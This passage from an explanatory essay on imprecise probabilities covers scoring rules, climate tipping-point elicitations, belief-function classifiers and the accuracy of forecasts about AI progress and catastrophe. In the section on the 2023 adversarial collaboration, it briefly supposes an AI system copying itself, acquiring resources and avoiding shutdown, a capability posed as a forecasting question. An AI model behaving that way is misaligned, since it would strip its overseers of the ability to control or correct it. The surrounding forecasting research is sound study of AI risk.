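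Fröhlich and Williamson prove general versions of both points. The true range never scores worse than any other forecast, so the score is proper. It isn't strictly proper, because in any decision problem a single probability does equally well for some sets of chances. But every rival forecast does worse than the true range in at least one decision problem. A range is therefore most useful when the forecaster doesn't know who will use it or what they stand to lose.

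A good score also no longer guarantees calibration. For a walker who counts carrying an umbrella as a loss of 7, the range and a single forecast of 0.3 both lead to leaving it at home, so they score the same. But the forecast of 0.3 implies an expected loss of 3, when it could be as high as 6. An insurer who charged 3 to cover the loss could go bankrupt. In an experiment on predicting who had a job, Fröhlich and Williamson built a range from 50 models, one for each US state. With a loss of 0.7 for wrongly predicting "no job" and 0.3 for wrongly predicting "job", the range had an average loss of 0.127 in the worst state, compared with 0.105 for the best single-probability model. But the range almost never understated the expected loss, while some of the other models understated it badly.

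Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, let the decision-maker talk to the forecaster first. Without that communication, they get another impossibility result: if honesty must be at least as good as lying under every probability in the forecaster's range, only scoring rules that give every forecast the same score qualify.

In their scheme, the decision-maker announces a rule for using the range, such as averaging it or taking the worst case, and pays the forecaster a share of the proceeds. The forecaster then can't lose by being honest, but other reports may pay equally well. If the rule is to average, reports of 0.2–0.6 and 0.4 lead to the same action. To make honesty strictly better, the decision-maker picks the rule at random after receiving the report, and tells the forecaster in advance only how likely each rule is. They might, for example, act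 on a randomly chosen point in the range. Someone who believes 0.2–0.6 but reports 0.4 would then make the decision-maker act on the wrong number almost every time.

The proof makes the strong assumption that forecasters value their own payment by whichever rule the decision-maker draws. A person with a range of 0.2–0.6 who always judges bets by its midpoint would prefer to report 0.4. With Brier penalties and every point in the range equally likely, reporting the full range would raise this person's average penalty by 0.013. The decision also has to be sensitive enough to reveal the forecast. For example, whether someone takes an umbrella doesn't show whether their forecast was 0.6 or 0.7.

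### What vaguer forecasts cost

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and test the usual defence of such language, that finer distinctions in foreign policy would be arbitrary.

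Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 percentage forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, from tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. They replaced the percentages with coarser values to match how analysts often express uncertainty. Phrases such as "we assess" divide the scale into two bins, levels of confidence divide it into three, and the official list of probability words divides it into seven, compared with 101 for whole percentages.

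Coarsening consistently made the forecasts less accurate. It could have improved their scores, because if events that you call 1% likely happen 10% of the time, rounding those forecasts up to 7% helps. Friedman and colleagues found that the result didn't depend on short time horizons, extreme probabilities, the choice of scoring rule or the subject of the question. They also found that a broad range of forecasters could make these fine distinctions, contrary to the idea that doing so takes special education, numeracy or cognitive style.

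Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. The Brier score formula gives a reason to expect this. The table gives the expected penalty for a calibrated forecaster if readers take each phrase to mean the middle of its bin.

| Scale | Credence of 0.02 | Credence of 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact number | 0.020 | 0.240 |
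| Seven bins | 0.022 | 0.242 |
| Three bins | 0.041 | 0.250 |
| Two bins | 0.073 | 0.263 |

Seven bins raise the penalty by 13% for the rare event and by less than 1% for the other.

The study supports Lewis's advice not to make a best guess less precise, at least for questions like these. But it isn't evidence against ranges as such, because the forecasters never chose a range, and someone who reports "2%, and probably between 1% and 5%" still gives the exact number.

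### Using the width as a weight

Lyon (2017) found in *Vague Credence* that a range can also be useful alongside a best guess. In the study, 350 people recruited online answered 30 questions about events up to a month away, such as the Academy Awards and the release of journalists in Egypt. They gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess for each question.

Lyon weighted each person's best guess by one minus the width of their range. If Ann says 0.8 with a range of 0.7–0.9, and Bob says 0.4 with a range of 0.1–0.7, their weights are 0.8 and 0.4. The combined forecast is

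(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67,

compared with 0.6 for a simple average. The forecaster who always says "0 to 1" gets no weight.

This weighting improved the group's Brier score by an average of 7.6% over equal weights, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.2% to 11.1%. Weighting the midpoints of the ranges instead of the best guesses improved it by only 4.8%, so the best guesses contained information that the ranges didn't. The results were similar among the most accurate tenth of participants.

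So the widths of people's ranges can be informative even though no strictly proper score exists for them. One can check this by seeing whether narrower ranges go with smaller errors. Thirty questions is a small sample, though. Lyon also paid everyone a flat dollar, and people who knew that a narrow range would give them more influence might exaggerate their confidence.

### When the answer never comes

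All of this evidence comes from questions whose answers became known. The tournament's organisers required every question to be precise enough for judges to record an outcome, and Lyon's participants predicted events over the next few weeks. Neither study can show that the difference between 2% and 4% is meaningful for a catastrophe later this century, or that people with narrower ranges know more about it. Skill at forecasting very rare events is hard to measure even when the questions resolve.

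For forecasts of human extinction, even the incentive to be honest fails, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty if it happened. A forecaster with credence p who reports q has an expected Brier penalty of (1 − p)q², which is lowest at q = 0 for any p below 1. Someone who cared only about their score would report 0, even if they thought extinction was almost certain.

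## How have these methods performed in climate science, engineering and machine learning?

Climate scientists have asked experts for probability ranges on questions nobody can yet score, such as the state of the ice sheets in 2200, and engineers have tried belief functions on systems they can't test fully. This work shows that people can apply the methods, but not that the resulting ranges are accurate. Researchers have been able to test the methods in machine learning, where they can check thousands of predictions against known answers.

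### Five climate tipping points

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked experts about five parts of the climate system in which a little extra warming might cause a disproportionate change:

- The Atlantic overturning circulation largely shuts down.
- Greenland becomes largely ice-free.
- The West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrates and leaves an archipelago.
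- At least half of the Amazon rainforest turns into savannah, grassland or seasonal forest.
- The Pacific shifts towards lasting El Niño conditions.

The experts estimated the probability of triggering a change, which means starting it or making it inevitable. They did not estimate when the change would be complete, because an ice sheet can take many centuries to melt. They considered three temperature paths up to 2200, with warming of less than 2 °C, 2 to 4 °C and more than 4 °C above the 2000 level.

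Fifty-two experts completed a computer questionnaire between October 2005 and April 2006. For each event they chose to comment on, they first said whether it was more likely to be triggered than not. They then marked which verbal labels, such as "unlikely", did not fit their belief, and finally gave a lower and an upper probability. The program checked the answers for consistency, and the experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

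Nine of the 52 experts declined to give any probabilities, even as ranges, which left 43. A third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1. Experts set the lower end of the range at zero in 71% of cases for low warming, but in only 10% for high warming. Kriegler and colleagues thought that letting experts answer zero partly corrected for a known bias, in which asking about an event makes it seem more likely. An expert could express concern with the upper number and doubt with the lower one.

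To combine the ranges, they averaged the lower limits and the upper limits separately, using only the experts who rated their own knowledge of the event most highly. They had no record of past accuracy to base weights on, so they tried equal weights, and then let each expert's weight vary by up to 50% or 100% from the equal share, choosing the weights that made the pooled range widest. Suppose four experts give lower limits of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Equal weights give a pooled lower limit of 0.25. Letting the weights vary by 50% reduces it to 0.15, and letting them vary by 100% reduces it to 0.05, which is the average for the two experts with the lowest limits.

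Finally, they calculated the probability of triggering at least one of the five events, which can't be lower than the probability of the most likely event or higher than the sum of all five probabilities. They also used the experts' estimates of how much one event would change the probability of another, such as how losing one ice sheet would affect the chance of losing the other.

| Warming since 2000 | Lower limit, equal weights | Lower limit, weights varying by up to 100% |
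| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 2 °C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 °C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Above 4 °C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Kriegler and colleagues chose the more cautious figures, 0.16 and 0.56, as their main results. The upper limits were almost no use because they were all about 1, except for low warming with equal weights, where the limit was 0.86.

Even the cautious lower limits were well above the probabilities of catastrophe in economic models of the time. One model put the probability of losing a quarter of the world's output at 0.012 for 2.5 °C of warming and 0.068 for 6 °C. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how much a tipping event would cost. The range was still useful, because the conclusion depended only on its lower end. A single best guess from each expert would probably have supported the same conclusion, since a guess inside each range can't be below its lower limit. For low warming,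 the cautious range ran from 0 to about 1, so it gave no guidance.

Later researchers often went back to single probabilities. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* describes running a model with 11,000 combinations of assumptions for each temperature path, and defines "tipping risk" as the percentage of runs in which at least one of four elements tips. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* puts the probability of passing Greenland's threshold this century at 24.8% under a 1.5 °C goal, but warns that such figures depend largely on the assumed probability distribution. Much of the precision that makes 24.8% look far more informative than a range of 0 to 1 therefore comes from the assumptions.

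The elicitation applied the method but didn't test it, because the experts' answers can't be scored yet. Even when a tipping point is triggered, it may be hard to observe. Participation was also voluntary, so experts who worried about tipping points may have been more likely to take part.

### Belief functions for climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 2005, Elmar Kriegler and Hermann Held expressed uncertainty about climate sensitivity and other inputs as probability boxes, turned these into belief functions and ran them through a simple climate model. The resulting projections of warming this century were very imprecise.

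In 2008, Minh Ha-Duong combined the opinions of 16 experts on climate sensitivity, collected in 1995. The experts had read much of the same research, so Dempster's rule would have counted shared evidence repeatedly. Ha-Duong instead sorted them into schools of thought. He combined the opinions within each school using a cautious rule that doesn't assume independence, then combined the schools using the disjunctive rule, which assumes only that at least one school is right.

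A view therefore gains nothing from having many supporters, even if they reached it independently. Someone also has to decide who belongs to which school. Neither study could compare its ranges with the true sensitivity, because nobody knew it.

### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives its authors two scales for expressing uncertainty. The likelihood scale assigns probabilities to words. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "virtually certain" at least 99% and "unlikely" at most 33%. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees.

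The two scales resemble Keynes's distinction between the balance of evidence and its weight. But the IPCC has no formula that connects the scales, so a reader can't work out how much wider a range should be when confidence is medium instead of high.

David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public reads the IPCC's likelihood words in a study of 24 countries published in 2014. People took phrases such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought readers closer to the official meaning. The study tested communication, so it can't show whether statements the IPCC makes with high confidence turn out to be more accurate.

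### Scenarios without probabilities

In 2000, the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to assign them probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001. He argued that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is, and that if experts won't estimate this, less informed people will make their own guesses.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that the kind of probability used in natural science doesn't apply to social systems, because scientists can repeat an experiment but can't observe the 21st century more than once. Emissions also depend on choices people haven't made yet, and a scenario describes what would follow from a particular set of those choices.

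Later events gave Schneider's warning some support. Researchers published new scenarios in 2011, again without probabilities. Many studies then implicitly treated the one with the highest emissions, RCP8.5, as likely by calling it "business as usual". In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that this was misleading, because the scenario had been meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future.

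*Economic analysis of adaptive strategies for flood risk management under climate change* notes that the designers of many urban flood defences relied on a single climate scenario. In effect, they treated that scenario as certain, and damage could cost much more than expected if the scenario understates extreme weather. According to the same paper, getting probabilities from experts is also hard, because many climate experts refuse to take part in surveys that ask for them and those who do often disagree.

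This history is evidence against giving no information about likelihood, but not for preferring single probabilities to ranges. Stating that RCP8.5 had a probability of, say, at most 10% might have prevented much of the confusion.

### Engineering

Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering work on US nuclear weapons, promoted belief functions in the early 2000s under the name evidence theory. One Sandia report, by Kari Sentz and Scott Ferson, reviewed the rules for combining evidence. Another, by Ferson and colleagues, explained how to build probability boxes and belief functions from sparse data.

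Sandia researchers also set problems for trying out rival methods. In the simplest, y = (a + b)^a, and all you know is that a is between 0.1 and 1 and b is between 0 and 1, so y is between about 0.69 and 2.

Suppose that a part fails if y is above 1.7 and that you may approve it only if its probability of failure is below 5%. A belief function puts all its mass on the stated ranges, so failure has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1, and you can't approve the part. If you instead spread your credence evenly over the possible values of a and b, the probability of failure is about 2.5%, so you can approve it.

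The decisions differ only because the second analyst assumed that every value was equally likely. The belief function makes it obvious that the data don't determine the decision. You might then notice that the part can fail only if a is above about 0.86, so measuring a could be enough. A careful probabilistic analyst could also find this by trying several distributions.

Problems like this show how methods differ but not which is the most accurate, because there is no real part whose failures one could count. The Sandia reports explained and demonstrated techniques but did not follow engineering decisions to see whether belief functions improved them. Such evidence may also be slow to arrive, since Kutej and Rass found that risk management still relies mostly on probabilistic methods and that many fields make only limited practical use of methods for representing uncertainty.

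### Classifiers that output belief functions

An image classifier usually gives each possible label a probability. It can give a wrong label a very high probability, especially on pictures unlike those in its training data. *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) presents a classifier that outputs a belief function instead. For a blurry photo, it might put a mass of 0.6 on {cat}, 0.3 on {cat, dog} and 0.1 on the set of all labels.

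With 100 labels there are about 10³⁰ possible sets, so the classifier can't use them all. Before training, a program finds the sets of labels whose images look most alike and keeps a limited number of them, for example 200, along with the 100 single labels. During training, the network learns to give a Belief of 1 to every set that contains the correct label and 0 to the others. Keeping a few well-chosen sets often worked better than using all of them, even when there were only ten labels.

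Manchingal and colleagues compared their network with a standard one and with a deep ensemble, which here averaged the predictions of five separately trained networks. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photos with 10 and 100 labels, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. They also tested whether the networks gave unfamiliar images higher uncertainty. The score for this is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

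| Test | Belief functions | Deep ensemble | Standard network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | 71.6% | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 79.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 against photos of house numbers | 0.949 | 0.938 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 against photos of landscapes and buildings | 0.974 | 0.943 | 0.878 |
| ImageNet against deliberately difficult images | 0.604 | 0.554 | 0.543 |

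Two Bayesian methods were less accurate than the standard network on all three collections. The belief-function network was about as fast as the standard one, while the ensemble was far slower.

These are real tests, because the correct labels are known, but the inventors ran the comparison themselves. They trained all the networks under similar conditions and did not tune each rival for its best performance, which they thought was fairer. On another network design, a vision transformer, the standard version was slightly more accurate (87.2% against 86.8%).

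It is also unclear how much uncommitted mass contributed to these results. All the scores in the table use the pignistic probability, so the network's belief functions were converted to ordinary probabilities before scoring. Learning which labels resemble each other might have helped even without a way to express ignorance. The gap between the lower and upper probability of the likeliest label is a more direct measure of ignorance. It averaged 0.007 on CIFAR-10 and 0.260 on house numbers, as one would hope. But it averaged 0.238 on ordinary ImageNet photos and 0.272 on the difficult ones, a small difference compared with its variation between images.

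Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, extended the approach to language models and to recognising the weather for autonomous racing cars.

### Do credal sets contain the right answer?

A photo has one correct label, which can't directly show whether a range of probabilities contains the true probability. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, therefore used data that many people had labelled. In one collection, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If 60 of them said that it follows, the researchers treated 60% as the true probability. The other two collections contained small photos and MRI scans that radiologists had rated for quality.

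The method keeps every model that explains the training data nearly as well as the best one. Suppose a fair coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. The best estimate of its probability of heads is then 0.6, and the true value of 0.5 has 82% of the likelihood of that estimate. If you keep only models with at least 90% of the best likelihood, you wrongly exclude the true value. Lowering the threshold to 80% includes it but widens the range of probabilities.

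Löhr and colleagues compared five ways of producing credal sets and found the same trade-off between including the true probabilities and keeping the set small. Their method could reach high coverage, while some other methods gave narrow sets that often missed the true probabilities. But when they lowered the threshold from 100% to 20%, the score for telling CIFAR-10 photos from house numbers fell from 0.948 to 0.582, little better than guessing, because the sets were now wide for familiar images too.

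A method can therefore do well on one test and poorly on another. Credal deep ensembles, in which each network predicts intervals, detect unfamiliar data better than standard ensembles, according to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). But in the comparison by Löhr and colleagues, the credal sets these ensembles produced shrank almost to single points and had low coverage. Researchers still have no consensus on how to construct credal sets in a principled way that also works for large models, according to *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026).

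### The same predictions, represented in two ways

When a credal classifier beats a Bayesian one, the reason may be that its underlying network is better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, removed this difference by representing the same several predictions, all from one network or ensemble, in two ways. The first gave every prediction equal weight, as a practical Bayesian would. The second kept only the lowest and highest probability for each label and formed a credal set from these ranges.

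They then tested three measures of uncertainty for each representation, on 14 benchmarks and with six types of model. Neither representation was better in every test. In telling CIFAR-10 photos from images of house numbers, the three credal measures averaged 0.780, 0.804 and 0.830, while the three for weighted predictions averaged 0.766, 0.769 and 0.817. The best credal measure scored 0.013 higher than the best measure for weighted predictions, but the best and worst measures within each representation differed by about 0.05. When the task was to decide which images to pass to a human expert, the best measures for the two representations scored almost the same.

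This is the fairest of these comparisons for choosing between a set and a distribution, and it gives little reason to expect a large gain from either. Wang and colleagues left out belief functions because they knew of no general way to build them from the same predictions.

### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning, a popular approach that needs less computation, trains one network to output an amount of evidence for each label. With two labels, evidence of 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog" gives masses of 6/10 and 2/10 and leaves 2/10 uncommitted, so the range for "cat" is 0.6 to 0.8. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model gives the same range after six successes in eight trials with s = 2. But the evidence in Walley's model is a count of actual trials, whereas the network has to learn how much evidence to output.

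The main criticism is that the network's numbers don't behave like counts of evidence. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) presents a theorem that, on familiar kinds of data, the uncertainty these methods attribute to lack of knowledge stays constant even with unlimited training data. In experiments, more training data raised accuracy but hardly changed the reported uncertainty. In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025), Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, who favour belief functions and credal sets, make a similar complaint about many of the training objectives.

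This is a serious failure, because uncertainty from lack of knowledge should shrink as knowledge grows. It comes from how the networks learn their evidence, not from the mathematics of belief functions. But it shows that a number labelled "ignorance" may not measure ignorance, and the only way to find out is to vary the evidence and check whether the number changes.

### When the range changed the decision

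Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, simulated a car that can take a short route through three hazardous squares or a longer, safe detour. The short route is better on average, but the car crashes on about 27% of trips. The software plans from past records, which contain many observations of the safe squares but few of the hazardous ones.

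Three versions of the software used the same records. The first estimated the crash rate from past frequencies and maximised the average reward, and it always took the short route. The second used the same estimate but gave most weight to the worst outcomes. It avoided the hazard once the records showed the danger, but when they contained no crashes, it estimated the risk as zero and drove in. The third also gave most weight to the worst outcomes, but it used a range of crash rates compatible with the records. It never crashed, however few observations it had.

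Here the range clearly changed the decision, and the simulation could show that it prevented crashes. But the range was compared with a single best-fitting estimate, which puts the risk at zero if no crashes have happened yet. A Bayesian who started with equal credence in every crash rate would still see a risk. After five safe crossings of each hazardous square, they would give the next crossing of a square a 1/7 chance of a crash, and the whole short route a chance of about 37%. With the same concern for the worst outcomes, they would also take the detour.

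## How accurate have numerical forecasts about AI been?

Researchers can't check a forecast of AI catastrophe by running thousands of simulations, as they can with a forecast of a car's crash rate. But many of the people who made such forecasts also predicted nearer events, such as AI scores on mathematics tests. On those questions, most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. These results are only weak evidence about who is right on catastrophe.

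### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. By Williams's count, 89 were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-run questions, and 80 were experts on AI or on other threats such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The tournament's organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find. The tournament therefore also rewarded persuasive explanations and, on the long-run questions, rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, a method known as reciprocal scoring.

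Reciprocal scoring should bring out honest forecasts if effort brings people closer to the truth and they have no better way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that effort helps much with AI catastrophe, because there is so little evidence to find. They add that forecasters in any later tournament could start from this tournament's published medians.

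| By 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The median probabilities of extinction differ by a factor of eight, but the AI experts disagreed even more among themselves. A quarter of them put the probability at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less, a 48-fold difference. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed neither side's forecasts much, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

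### Eight weeks of argument

One possible explanation was that people hadn't had enough time to understand each other. In April and May 2023, the Institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the 22 participants were chosen. The eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

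The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years.

| | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

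The medians differed by a factor of 250 at the start and about 170 at the end. The means differed by a factor of only about 50 at both times, because a few skeptics gave much higher figures than the rest. The skeptics' initial forecasts ranged from one in a billion to 3%. Neither ratio is an estimate of how much experts in general disagree, since the organisers chose people because they disagreed.

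Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to AI that spring, after the release of the language model GPT-4. Only one cited a fact about the underlying argument, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs.

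Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming doesn't explain much of it either. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If an AI catastrophe requires AI this capable, the final medians imply that the chance of catastrophe given such AI is about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group.

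Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts the most on average. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, on average. The skeptics mostly wanted demonstrations of danger, while the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

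The groups were much closer about the long run. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, such as AI halving the population or making people's lives very bad. But the skeptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the concerned group in 2045. Much of the gap before 2100 therefore comes from timing. Severity explains less of it, since the median forecasts that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100 were still 1% for the skeptics and 32% for the concerned group.

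### The questions with answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
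| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four ratios multiply to 65 in the experts' favour, but multiplying them assumes that the results are independent. The results probably share a cause, which is that language models improved faster than people thought. Anyone who didn't expect that would tend to do badly on all four questions, so the evidence in the experts' favour is considerably weaker than 65 to 1.

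Over all 38 questions, the experts had no clear lead. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, as the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

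The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon capture.

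### More forecasts, and more surprises

The Institute started a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median expert forecast of 60% that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard problems in mathematics. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may take years to validate the result. If the result holds up, a forecast of 60% gets a respectable Brier penalty of 0.16. The penalty would have been the same if the solution had come in 2039, so a good score on a question with a distant deadline can coexist with a large error about timing.

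The panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts with a shorter deadline. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panel members predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The best result when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new model.

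*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored a wider collection of forecasts from the previous 18 months, including Todd's own.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
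| Share of work tasks done with AI by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress) | about $65 billion |

Todd had been more optimistic about both tests than most forecasters. Mathematics surprised people the most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The leaders of AI companies did much better, since what they predicted would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on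 economic output or employment.

Todd chose which forecasts to include, so this is a less systematic test than the tournament. Many of Todd's forecasts were also too low for the same reason. Todd explains that AI began to improve faster in 2024, and that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. These forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

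Forecasts one year ahead have sometimes been accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were further below the results on OSWorld, a test of using a computer (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and on Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62% forecast, 82% actual).

Experts have not always underestimated AI progress, either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an older survey of 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. Progress in language models then surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to Planned Obsolescence. Adjusting the older survey's forecasts on the assumption that experts always underestimate AI would have made them less accurate.

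### Errors in level and errors in ranking

It is fairly clear that most forecasts of what AI could do between 2022 and 2026 were too low. It is much less clear which forecasters were more accurate. If everyone's forecasts are too low, that is a reason to raise them all, but it doesn't show whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone who used the tournament's numbers at all should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that trained forecasters beat subject experts. However, the experts did better on the tournament's four AI questions.

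Even that ranking may be out of date, since superforecasters may have learned the most from their large errors in 2022. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society in 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, while experts had raised theirs by 0.20.

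The forecasters' ranges have been poor too. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answers to questions about AI. On a question about how AI would do in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result would fall inside more than half of them. These readers were therefore overconfident, whatever the result turns out to be.

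Asking one expert for a range also misses much of the uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts.

### What does this imply about catastrophe?

In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. If the more accurate forecasters had given AI catastrophe consistently higher or lower probabilities, that would have been a reason to move towards their estimates. But forecasters differed little in accuracy, and the short-run questions covered at most three years, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

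The errors in level matter more, because people who expect faster progress also expect more danger. The panel's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The survey gave a slow scenario for progress up to 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

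| Median expert | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose someone accepts both figures for 2100 and, for simplicity, considers no other scenario. If they begin with a 20% chance of rapid progress, their probability of catastrophe is (0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 2%) = 3.6%. If the recent surprises persuade them to raise the 20% to 60%, their probability of catastrophe rises to 6.8%. Benchmark results can justify such a revision, but they can't test the 2% and the 10%, which depend on what AI systems would do and how people would respond. The skeptics and the concerned group disagreed mostly about those two questions.

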